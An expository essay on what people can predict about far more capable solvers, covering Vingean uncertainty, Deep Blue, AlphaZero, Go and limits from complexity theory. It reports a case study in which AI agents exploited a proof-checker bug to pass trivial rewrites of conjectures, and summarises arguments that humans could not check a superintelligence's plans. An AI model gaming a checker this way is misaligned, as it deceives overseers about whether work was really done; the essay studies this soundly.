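# Predicting how AI will solve problems in domains people cannot model

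## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who forecast what advanced AI will do must often discuss problems that nobody has solved yet. They may not know enough about the area to recognise a solution if they saw one. What can they still predict about a solver, human or machine, that is much more capable than they are?

Air conditioning is the usual example. Suppose somebody in the 10th century hears that people a thousand years later keep their houses cool in summer, and has to guess how. They understand the problem and could suggest decent ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or leading water from the stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner and, more importantly, would not expect one to work even if somebody handed them the exact blueprint. In an air conditioner, a motor compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas gives off its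 heat outdoors and turns liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a pipe at lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold, and a fan blows the room's air across that pipe. Someone who does not know that pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity can turn a motor, could not tell from the blueprint that the machine would cool a room.

This reader lacks background facts, not cleverness, since people in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th. The choice of century doesn't affect the argument, and sources differ on it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work with many pages on AI safety, sets the story in the 11th century, and *AGI Ruin*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), sets it in the 13th.

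### Four things to predict

The 10th-century guesser could still correctly predict that people with a thousand more years of craft would find some way to cool a house. People can predict four separate things about a problem: whether anyone will solve it, when, what the answer is, and where the solution lies, meaning which move, method or design will work. The answer and the solution are easy to confuse. For a mathematical conjecture, the answer is "true" or "false", while the solution is a proof, and a person can be sure of the answer without any idea how the proof would go.

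*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, gives an example that distinguishes all four. A visitor to an unfamiliar city is driven to the airport by a local friend. At each junction the visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but they confidently expect to reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get them there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the streets.

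Another question about the drive is whether any route reaches the airport within forty minutes at rush hour. The visitor may correctly predict that they will catch the flight and that such a route exists, but be wrong about when they will arrive and unable to name a single street on the route. Conversely, a passenger who knows the friend's habits might predict every turn up to the ring road, but not that a crash has closed both lanes there and they will miss the flight.

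An outcome prediction is a prediction of the result a solver will reach, such as a win, a proof or an arrival. A location prediction is a prediction of where among the candidates the solution lies. As a solver gets stronger, an observer grows more sure of its result but less sure of its actions, which is called Vingean uncertainty after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The observer therefore tends to become more confident in outcome predictions than in location predictions.

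*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed a scheme for classifying predictions about the development of AI and tried out its tools on five well-known cases, including the claims of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. The four targets above apply to one problem at a time, and they show how little a typical forecast specifies. Someone who predicts that AI will find a room-temperature superconductor by 2035 has said whether and when it will succeed, but nothing about the material.

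### Domains, models and richness

A domain is a problem area with its own possible actions and rules, such as chess, chemistry or number theory. Having a model of a domain means knowing enough to work out what an action in it would lead to. The 10th-century guesser has a fair model of shade and running water but none of refrigeration. The search space of a problem is the set of all its candidate solutions, such as every line of play in chess or every molecule that might be the drug being sought.

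A domain is rich when its search space is too large and irregular for people to search and when its known rules do not easily bound what a solver could achieve.

Irregularity matters as much as size. The sum of two 170-digit numbers is one of roughly 10^170 candidates, but a child can find it with a pencil by following the rules of addition. The condition about bounds is a separate one, needed because rules that bound what can happen let an observer be certain of some things without searching. Chess has far more positions than anyone could look through, but a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however strong the player who moves it.

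### From noughts and crosses to the physical world

Noughts and crosses is among the poorest domains. Nine cells with three states each give at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. Only 5,478 can arise in play, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same board. A patient person can master the whole game, so even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, as Arbital points out. The same is true of a superintelligence, which is an AI system that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

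In chess, only the amount of searching changes. The computer scientist John Tromp, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated the figure in his title by drawing 2 million positions at random and determining, with a good deal of help, whether each could arise in a legal game. A computer that examined a billion positions a second would need about a billion billion times the age of the universe to get through them all. People know every rule and can check whether a move is legal or a king is in checkmate, but they cannot see far enough ahead to say which of the thirty-five or so available moves is best.

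Go is larger than chess, though its rules are, if anything, simpler. Its board has 361 points, which allow about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and a player typically has about 250 moves to choose from. How rich such a game is depends on who is searching. No human could search all of the roughly 10^20 positions in draughts, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

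Nobody has a full list of the actions available in the physical world, or of its rules. This also applies to games when people play them in person. Someone who wants to win at chess can annoy their opponent, bribe them, or swap two pieces while they look away.

Programs have won in this way without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by trial and selection, describes a 1997 contest in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry encoded its moves in a way that let it choose squares extremely far from the play. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Even a perfect model of five-in-a-row would not have predicted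 those wins, because they resulted from the computers' limited memory, which is not part of the game. By this measure, noughts and crosses played by real machines or people is a richer domain than Go considered only as a set of rules.

### Better search and unknown causes

A solution can surprise people because the solver searched better than they did within rules they know, or because it used causes unknown to them.

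The design of gravitational-wave detectors is a case of better search. These detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) used an AI method to search the enormous space of possible layouts. The method found more than 50 that outperform the current plans for the next generation of detectors under realistic constraints, and some of them looked unorthodox. But the search stayed within known physics. The physicists could calculate how well each layout would perform, and they later made sense of the unorthodox ones.

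A solver also doesn't need to be smarter than people overall to surprise them in this way. It may be searching a part of the space that humans handle badly, and Arbital suggests reading most stories about surprising algorithms this way. The five-in-a-row contest fits this reading, because no student in that class needed a new fact about the world to understand why a program that runs out of memory crashes.

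The air conditioner is a case of unknown causes, so the stronger term applies. A solver is strongly uncontainable to a group of people when it can use strategies that they would not expect to work even if given an exact description, because they lack the background facts. ("Containing" a solver means being able to hold all its options in mind.) Whether the term applies depends on the solver, the audience and the domain. People from the 20th century are strongly uncontainable to people from the 10th at cooling a house, but not at noughts and crosses on paper. Strong uncontainability is a weaker condition than being beyond all understanding, since a good teacher could explain an air conditioner to someone from the 10th century, though not to a chimpanzee.

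One can distinguish the two reasons by imagining that people are given the finished solution and asking whether they could use what they already know to establish that it works. The test is harder to apply than it sounds, even in chess, where a grandmaster may mistake the best move for a blunder. But playing out the variations will correct the mistake without any new fact about chess. The 10th-century reader could study the blueprint for years and probably still be unable to establish that it works without an experiment.

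*AGI Ruin* relies on both reasons. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches options that people do not, and that any decisive act people cannot already carry out will draw on facts about the world that the AI has worked out and they have not. He concludes that humans could not check such a plan before the AI carried it out. The detector layouts are far less consequential than the plans he has in mind, but they show a gap in the general form of the argument, because people could check those designs despite not having found them. His conclusion needs the further premise that the plan depends on facts people have not discovered. Whether it would must vary with the domain.

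### Arguments about strong uncontainability

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) reproduces Arbital's list of two general arguments for and two against expecting a much more capable AI to be strongly uncontainable.

Two arguments support the view that AI could find solutions people cannot foresee. The first is that some domains are complex and poorly understood. Human psychology is the standard example, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it often came as a surprise. The second is historical. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen what people in the 20th would be able to do, and there is little reason to think the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

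On the other side, people seem to know some domains very well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can believe that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The last argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that such an old and large universe shows no sign of other civilisations. This absence would be harder to explain if some undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places the traveller had never been, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what even the most powerful agents could do.

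The chemistry argument and the psychology argument can both be right about their own domains. An AI might be strongly uncontainable when persuading a person and fairly containable when mixing reagents. The historical argument is harder to weigh. The thousand years between the two centuries included a vast number of experiments as well as a great deal of thinking, so a machine that had only done more thinking would be a looser parallel, though it might run experiments too. The arguments against put limits on the results an AI can achieve, but they are little help in predicting how it would achieve them. For example, knowing that lead will not become gold doesn't help anyone guess which of the permitted molecules will cure a disease.

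### Whether past success carries over

People predict well in some domains without following every step. Economists can often say whether buyers will buy more or less when a price rises, even though they don't know what any one buyer is thinking. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its mechanism. Mathematicians have sometimes correctly believed a statement decades before anyone proved it. The question is whether this success extends to predicting what a much stronger solver would find.

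Some writers think part of it does. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who would use the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. But he allows that people might do better than chance, and because his claim concerns actions, it does not rule out predicting outcomes. A 10th-century farmer's considerable skill at forecasting crops and weather, however, would not have helped with the blueprint.

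Ted Sanders uses the chess program AlphaZero to examine this question in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a person). AlphaZero was far stronger than any human, and even the best players could not understand some of its moves. Yet its play mostly agreed with human theory, and it found no secret shortcut to winning. In a reply, Clancy suggested that chess may be too constrained to have room for radically new ideas, and proposed Go as a comparison. If a superhuman Go program found more that people had missed, that would suggest that superintelligence gains more power as the space of strategies grows larger and more open. AlphaZero's agreement with human theory would then be poor evidence about chemistry or engineering, where the space is even more open.

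## Predicting a stronger solver's result without predicting its moves

Vernor Vinge met this difficulty in his fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes it far cleverer. Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. An author can call a character a genius and let the character solve in a second what took the author a month to look up. But the author can't write a plot that depends on a plan only a greater mind could devise, because the author would have to devise the plan.

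Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, extended the problem from fiction to forecasting. He expected machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He was unwilling to say what would follow the arrival of such machines, but he was fairly precise about its timing, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

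### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's wins

Yudkowsky's version of the argument uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If one of its programmers could predict its move in any position, that programmer could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of the programmers could play nearly that well, so none of them could predict its moves.

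Deep Blue's programmers had written the rule it used to compare positions, so they knew it would steer the game towards positions that favoured its own side. They therefore expected it to win even though they could not predict its moves, a situation called Vingean uncertainty.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the claim about moves only when the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the person predicts without help from a machine. A reader asks in a comment whether somebody could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict every move. In principle they could, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years for three minutes. The principle is about what people can work out by their own understanding in time to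 use it.

A weaker player can also predict something about the next move. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes himself as a very weak player who plays perhaps two games a year, and lists what he could predict about Kasparov. Kasparov is more likely to open by pushing his king's pawn than the pawn in front of his king's knight. He will not make a move that allows immediate checkmate. He will probably not leave his queen where his opponent can take it, though he might if he sees a reason to sacrifice it. Yudkowsky also predicts that Kasparov will win. Predicting every move exactly would take more than Kasparov's skill, because the forecaster would also have to know which mistakes Kasparov would make.

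Probabilities for moves can also be well calibrated without being informative. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. In a position with 37 legal moves, someone who knows only the rules can give each move a probability of 1/37 and be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will be played. But they lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen. Suppose two people answer ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets nine right, while the other is 80% sure of each and gets eight right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first discriminates better. A forecaster predicting a much stronger player's moves may stay calibrated but should expect to discriminate poorly.

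### RandomBlue

A thought experiment separates uncertainty about the moves from uncertainty about the result. A chess player facing Deep Blue writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. An imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. (In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky builds the same kind of opponent from his guesses about Kasparov.) The player's prediction of the next move is therefore identical for both opponents, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

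Suppose, for example, that the forecaster gives 55% to a quiet knight move, 34% to an exchange of bishops and 11% to a move that appears to give the queen away. Because they don't expect Deep Blue to throw away its queen, the 11% is their estimate of the chance that the move is the best on the board for a reason they have missed. So if Deep Blue plays it, it is almost certainly good. RandomBlue plays it 11% of the time whether or not such a reason exists, so each time it plays the move, there is still an 89% chance that it simply loses the queen. RandomBlue's chance of blundering on this turn is therefore 0.11 × 0.89, or about 10%.

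If RandomBlue has a 10% chance of blundering on each move, its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. On average, it will blunder four times. The forecaster expects Deep Blue to make as many moves that look terrible in the same span, but still expects to lose to it.

The same move probabilities can support opposite forecasts of the game because they leave out how the choice of move depends on the position. Deep Blue plays the queen sacrifice when it works, while RandomBlue picks at random from the forecaster's probabilities, whether or not the sacrifice works. The forecaster cannot calculate whether it does. Someone who could follow every line of play to the end would know, and would be nearly certain of Deep Blue's choice, so a RandomBlue built from their probabilities would play like Deep Blue.

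Forecasting a pinball machine requires no such extra knowledge. Anyone who knows the probability of each bounce at each point can calculate how likely the ball is to end up in the hole at the bottom. For Deep Blue, the forecaster also has to know that it chooses its moves because they lead to a win. If Deep Blue makes a move that the forecaster thought very unlikely, they should therefore worry that the move is good for a reason they missed, whereas they should be pleased if RandomBlue makes the same move.

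A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that how well RandomBlue plays depends on who supplies the probabilities. If Kasparov forecast his own moves and RandomBlue chose among them using his probabilities, it would be a formidable opponent. With a 1% chance of a blunder on each move, its chance of making at least one in 40 moves would be only about 33%. But a RandomBlue built from a weak player's forecasts is weaker than that player, because the player would at least choose the best move they could see every time.

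### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns the argument about copying Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be as smart as it is, which is doubtful. Someone with two identical calculators can use one to predict what the other will display, without being able to multiply. Someone with a copy of an AI, a record of everything it has been told and enough computing power could predict its decisions in much the same way. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy made the prediction, not the person, but then his proof, like Arbital's principle, covers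 only unaided people. Being smarter overall also doesn't mean being smarter in every domain. A careful person can match a superintelligence at noughts and crosses, and often predict its move, so the proof needs a domain where the machine is better.

Even if every step of Yampolskiy's proof holds, it shows only that a forecaster will get at least one of a system's decisions wrong. It is consistent with a commentator predicting none of Deep Blue's 40 moves, or 38 of them. The two missed moves might be the ones that decided the game, in which case the forecast would be little use to an opponent. The proof gives no figure for how much better than chance a forecaster can do.

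He does suggest measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes a forecaster's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he takes surprise to be proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample if surprise is measured on moves alone, because the forecaster finds its moves exactly as unlikely as Deep Blue's, even though RandomBlue plays worse than the forecaster. To tell the two apart, the forecaster has to look at who is winning.

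### Bostrom's reply and Vinge's narrower claim

Bostrom doubted that the future beyond Vinge's wall would be unpredictable. In the reply that Yampolskiy quotes, he predicted that a superintelligence would expand through space as a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that people could predict much more if they knew what the superintelligence valued. He reasoned that its creators should be able to influence its values, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. The world would then settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each containing as much as possible of something the creators cared about.

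These predictions have the same form as the prediction that Deep Blue will win, but they need more support. Deep Blue's programmers knew what counted as winning because the rules of chess define it. Bostrom has to assume that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and he acknowledges that a serious mistake could prevent this. Knowing the values would also leave much unknown. A person told that a superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible would still not know what it would build.

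Vinge's own position was less extreme than his metaphor. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing list post, reported that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply on the same list, claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he liked speculating about them, and ranked some scenarios by likelihood. He ranked a very fast takeoff from many small, widely distributed systems first. He ranked second a scenario with no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

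That narrower claim is compatible with Bostrom's. A forecaster who cannot follow the engineering might still correctly predict that a superintelligence will colonise space.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a more general argument, against theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes its five steps from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

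1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore theories that claim to predict history in this way are misguided.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the discovery would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof, but said he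 had developed one elsewhere, meant to show that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper's result applies only to a predictor foreseeing "its own" results, so it does not rule out predicting another's discoveries. A chemistry teacher, for example, can often say what a pupil will find in the laboratory next week. But this does not help people predict the discoveries of a machine that knows more than they do.

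Popper's argument is also about the content of knowledge. A laboratory that has begun to sequence an organism's genome can predict roughly when it will know the sequence, without knowing any of the letters it has yet to read. Similarly, a person can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Popper said his argument is compatible with predicting, as economists do, that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument applies only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the result.

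McDonough's example of a failed forecast is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun limited resources and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, but his mistake was to forecast as if no discovery would matter. A contemporary who predicted that people would find a way to grow far more food, without knowing how, would have been right about the outcome, but would still have needed a reason to think such a method existed.

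Publishing a forecast can also make it fail. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent it. A forecaster faces the same problem with any solver that can read the forecast and has a reason to prove it wrong.

### Processes that people can only run

Some processes are hard to predict even when their rules are fully known. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if working out its result takes about as much computation as running it.

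Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which consist of a row of black and white cells and a rule for producing the next row. If the rule is to swap the two colours everywhere, anyone can predict that the row after a million steps will match the starting row, because a million is even. Rule 30 is almost as short. In the next row, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of its left neighbour's colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern with large irregular regions. Wolfram had assumed that simple rules would behave simply, and found rule 30 only by having a computer run every rule of that kind.

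In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that behaviour is always reducible if it repeats or contains smaller copies of itself, but he thinks almost all other behaviour is irreducible. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, so no person or AI is sophisticated enough to skip their steps. The principle is unproven, and a reader can accept that irreducible processes exist without accepting that they are so common.

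Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, then gave it the top half of new patterns and had it predict the bottom half. It predicted simple behaviour well, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were often vaguely right and wrong in the details. The network was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger model would find.

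But even if there is no shortcut for predicting a system in detail, there may be one for predicting it roughly. Wolfram argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that people can predict with limited effort, and that science has mostly concentrated on these. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones without tracking the details.

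The prediction that Deep Blue will win is also coarse, but it works for a different reason. Israeli and Goldenfeld could leave out details that did not affect the large-scale pattern. In chess a single detail can decide the game, so the forecaster relies on Deep Blue to get the details right.

### Exact limits that exclude little

An AI cannot skip the steps of an irreducible process either, so one could also try to predict what a superintelligence will do by working out what no computer can do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider this approach in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, and find it less useful than one might hope. They think nobody can say today whether a superintelligence will cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics.

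Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives limits that hold exactly. For example, playing provably perfect chess would require an exhaustive search of a game tree too large for even very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not do it. But this limit excludes almost nothing that an opponent would care about, because programs beat every human with rules of thumb and a tiny fraction of that search.

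To rule out a useful solution, a theorist would have to prove that a problem is hard to solve even approximately. A few such results exist. Suppose someone wants to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, and each condition is met if at least one of three different yes-or-no choices goes a specified way. Making every choice by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee a fixed improvement on that fraction, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But this limit applies to the worst case, and the lists people care about may be much easier. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers understand far less about which problems lack good approximations than about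 the limits on exact solutions.

They also suspect the gap may be impossible to close for many interesting problems. Working out how good an approximation can be, and how much computation it would take, may itself be computationally irreducible, so the only way to know is to find the approximations and run them.

Genewein and colleagues take their example from data compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it exactly. Shorter programs can print only a rough version, and nobody can tell without running them how rough it will be at each length, or how many useful levels of roughness exist. Since a system that can compress data well can also predict it well, Genewein and colleagues argue that AI is unpredictable in the same way. However, the result is about strings in general, and they say only that it may apply to particular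 problems of interest. Protein design or fusion might have more structure for a theorist to exploit.

They recommend putting measurement first and using theory to complement it. Their main example is scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of existing models. They don't conclude that the abilities of a superintelligence are fundamentally unpredictable.

### What an outcome prediction needs

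People can predict a system's result without predicting its steps even when the system isn't intelligent. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature all winter without knowing when the boiler will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. They can do this because they know the setting, have seen the thermostat keep this room at its setting before, and have a boiler powerful enough for the coldest night. Predicting the result of a chess program or a superintelligence requires the same three things: a known goal, evidence of skill in the domain, and an attainable result.

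To predict a solver's result from its goal, an observer has to know which goal the solver is actually pursuing. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. An observer who thought all the agents were trying to prove the conjectures would have predicted the wrong result, and it would have been much safer to predict that the checker would accept many of their submissions.

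Partial knowledge of a goal supports only partial predictions. Genewein and colleagues expect the final goals of systems far beyond human level to be hard to predict, but they repeat a well-known argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire energy and computing hardware. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of a giant alien machine. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power was for.

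We can predict that a solver will succeed only if it has enough skill in the relevant domain. Deep Blue was also playing to win in February 1996, when Kasparov beat an earlier version by 4 to 2. The improved machine won by 3½ to 2½ fifteen months later. Its strength at chess was not evidence of strength in other domains. Arbital points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

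Chess ratings convert past results into a forecast. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The formula uses no information about the moves, but the ratings have to come from a record of many games. A solver has no record on a problem nobody has ever solved, so an observer has to judge how similar that problem is to the ones the solver has already solved.

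No amount of skill helps if the result is unattainable. A chess player with only a king left cannot win, because a king alone cannot give checkmate. With unsolved problems, people often don't know whether the result is attainable. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 60% chance that a conjecture has a proof, and a 90% chance that a certain AI would find the proof if there is one. The chance that the AI proves the conjecture is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If a stronger AI were certain to find any proof that exists, the chance would rise only to 60%.

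## Chess and Go: how far expert players foresaw what machines would play

Expert players know all the rules of chess and Go, so a program that surprises them must have searched better. Experts had also spent centuries writing about good play before any machine could beat them. Comparing their advice with what the strongest programs play gives an idea of how much people can foresee when the solver's only advantage is better search.

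### AlphaZero and human chess theory

Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, which trained a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. During a game, the program uses the network to decide which continuations to search. After less than 24 hours of training, it easily beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion.

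AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so Sanders takes its agreement with human theory as a sign that people had understood chess roughly correctly. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Researchers who examined its network found that it computed many of the things human players keep track of, such as which side has more material, and some that nobody could interpret. Experts could usually explain why one of its moves was a serious candidate, and many of the moves that puzzled them made sense after they played out a few variations. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Sanders thinks the main lessons people took from it were to push the pawn in front of the king's rook a little more often and to be a little less afraid of giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

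He expects something similar from a superintelligence. If people asked it how to make more paperclips, he thinks it would tell them to buy good equipment, choose cheap metal and build factories near sources of energy, much as a management consultant would. If they asked it for a fusion power plant, he expects it would start from the known ways of confining plasma and improve them through simulation and experiment, but more efficiently than people do.

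The agreement Sanders describes is mostly about general principles. A grandmaster in 1950 could have correctly predicted that a much stronger player would fight for the centre and keep its king safe. But several legal moves in a typical position fit that description, so the grandmaster couldn't have predicted from that alone which one AlphaZero would choose.

By 2017, players had also been preparing with very strong computers for years, and had already used them to correct some of the ideas that AlphaZero might otherwise have overturned. This can't explain all of the agreement between AlphaZero and human theory, since some of the openings AlphaZero rediscovered are centuries older than computers.

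### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

An expert may fail to predict a stronger program's move because they cannot calculate far enough, or because they are missing an idea they could learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top players could learn such ideas from AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in those numbers that distinguished the continuations AlphaZero chose from ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it and use it to choose moves, and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They used each of these patterns, which they called concepts, to select chess positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook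 on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to its own first row so that it can regroup its pieces on the queen's side.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions.

Solving one of these puzzles means predicting a stronger solver's move, so the result is direct evidence that people can get better at location prediction. It also suggests that some of AlphaZero's advantage came from ideas people can learn, which fits Schut and colleagues' suggestion that human players have habits about which ideas belong in which positions.

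But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had also discarded the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could pick up. The main limitation for forecasting is that the grandmasters needed to see AlphaZero's answers first, and there are no answers to study from a solver that doesn't exist yet.

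### Move 37 and the early corner invasion

Go players had to give up more of their beliefs than chess players did. According to Google DeepMind, its earlier program AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against different versions of itself. In March 2016 it played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 4–1.

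Move 37 of the second game became the standard example of a machine move that no expert foresaw. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players normally played this kind of move one line lower, because on the fifth line it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the edge. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

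Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. About 325 points on the board were empty, so somebody picking one at random would have been about 30 times more likely to play there. Expert training, which makes players far better than chance at finding most good moves, had made them worse than chance at finding this one. The move became the most famous of the match because it was so surprising, so it doesn't show how often AlphaGo surprised people. Lee played a comparably surprising move in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo had given that move, move 78, roughly the same chance of being played.

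The early 3-3 invasion is better evidence, because programs played it repeatedly. The 3-3 point lies on the third line from both edges of a corner. If the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point, diagonally next to it, a player can invade at 3-3 and usually take the corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to tell players to wait until such a wall would be worth less. The new programs often invaded in the first few moves, and professionals who had thought this was bad began doing it too.

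The change went beyond openings. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, to examine professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, they had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random many times and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. From this they calculated "strategic tension", which is high when one move can affect several parts of the board at once.

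Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stabilized above its old level. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, as the programs do. AlphaGo can't have caused the early part of the rise, which happened before it appeared. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, so other changes in how people played may have contributed.

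### Whether surprise grows with the richness of the game

Clancy had suggested that chess might be too constrained for radically new ideas and proposed Go as a test. The results from Go seem to support him. One commenter on Sanders's essay added noughts and crosses to the comparison. A perfect program surprises nobody at noughts and crosses, AlphaZero mostly agreed with human chess theory, and Go programs changed how professionals open the game. If this trend continues into the physical world, a superintelligence would surprise people much more than Sanders expects.

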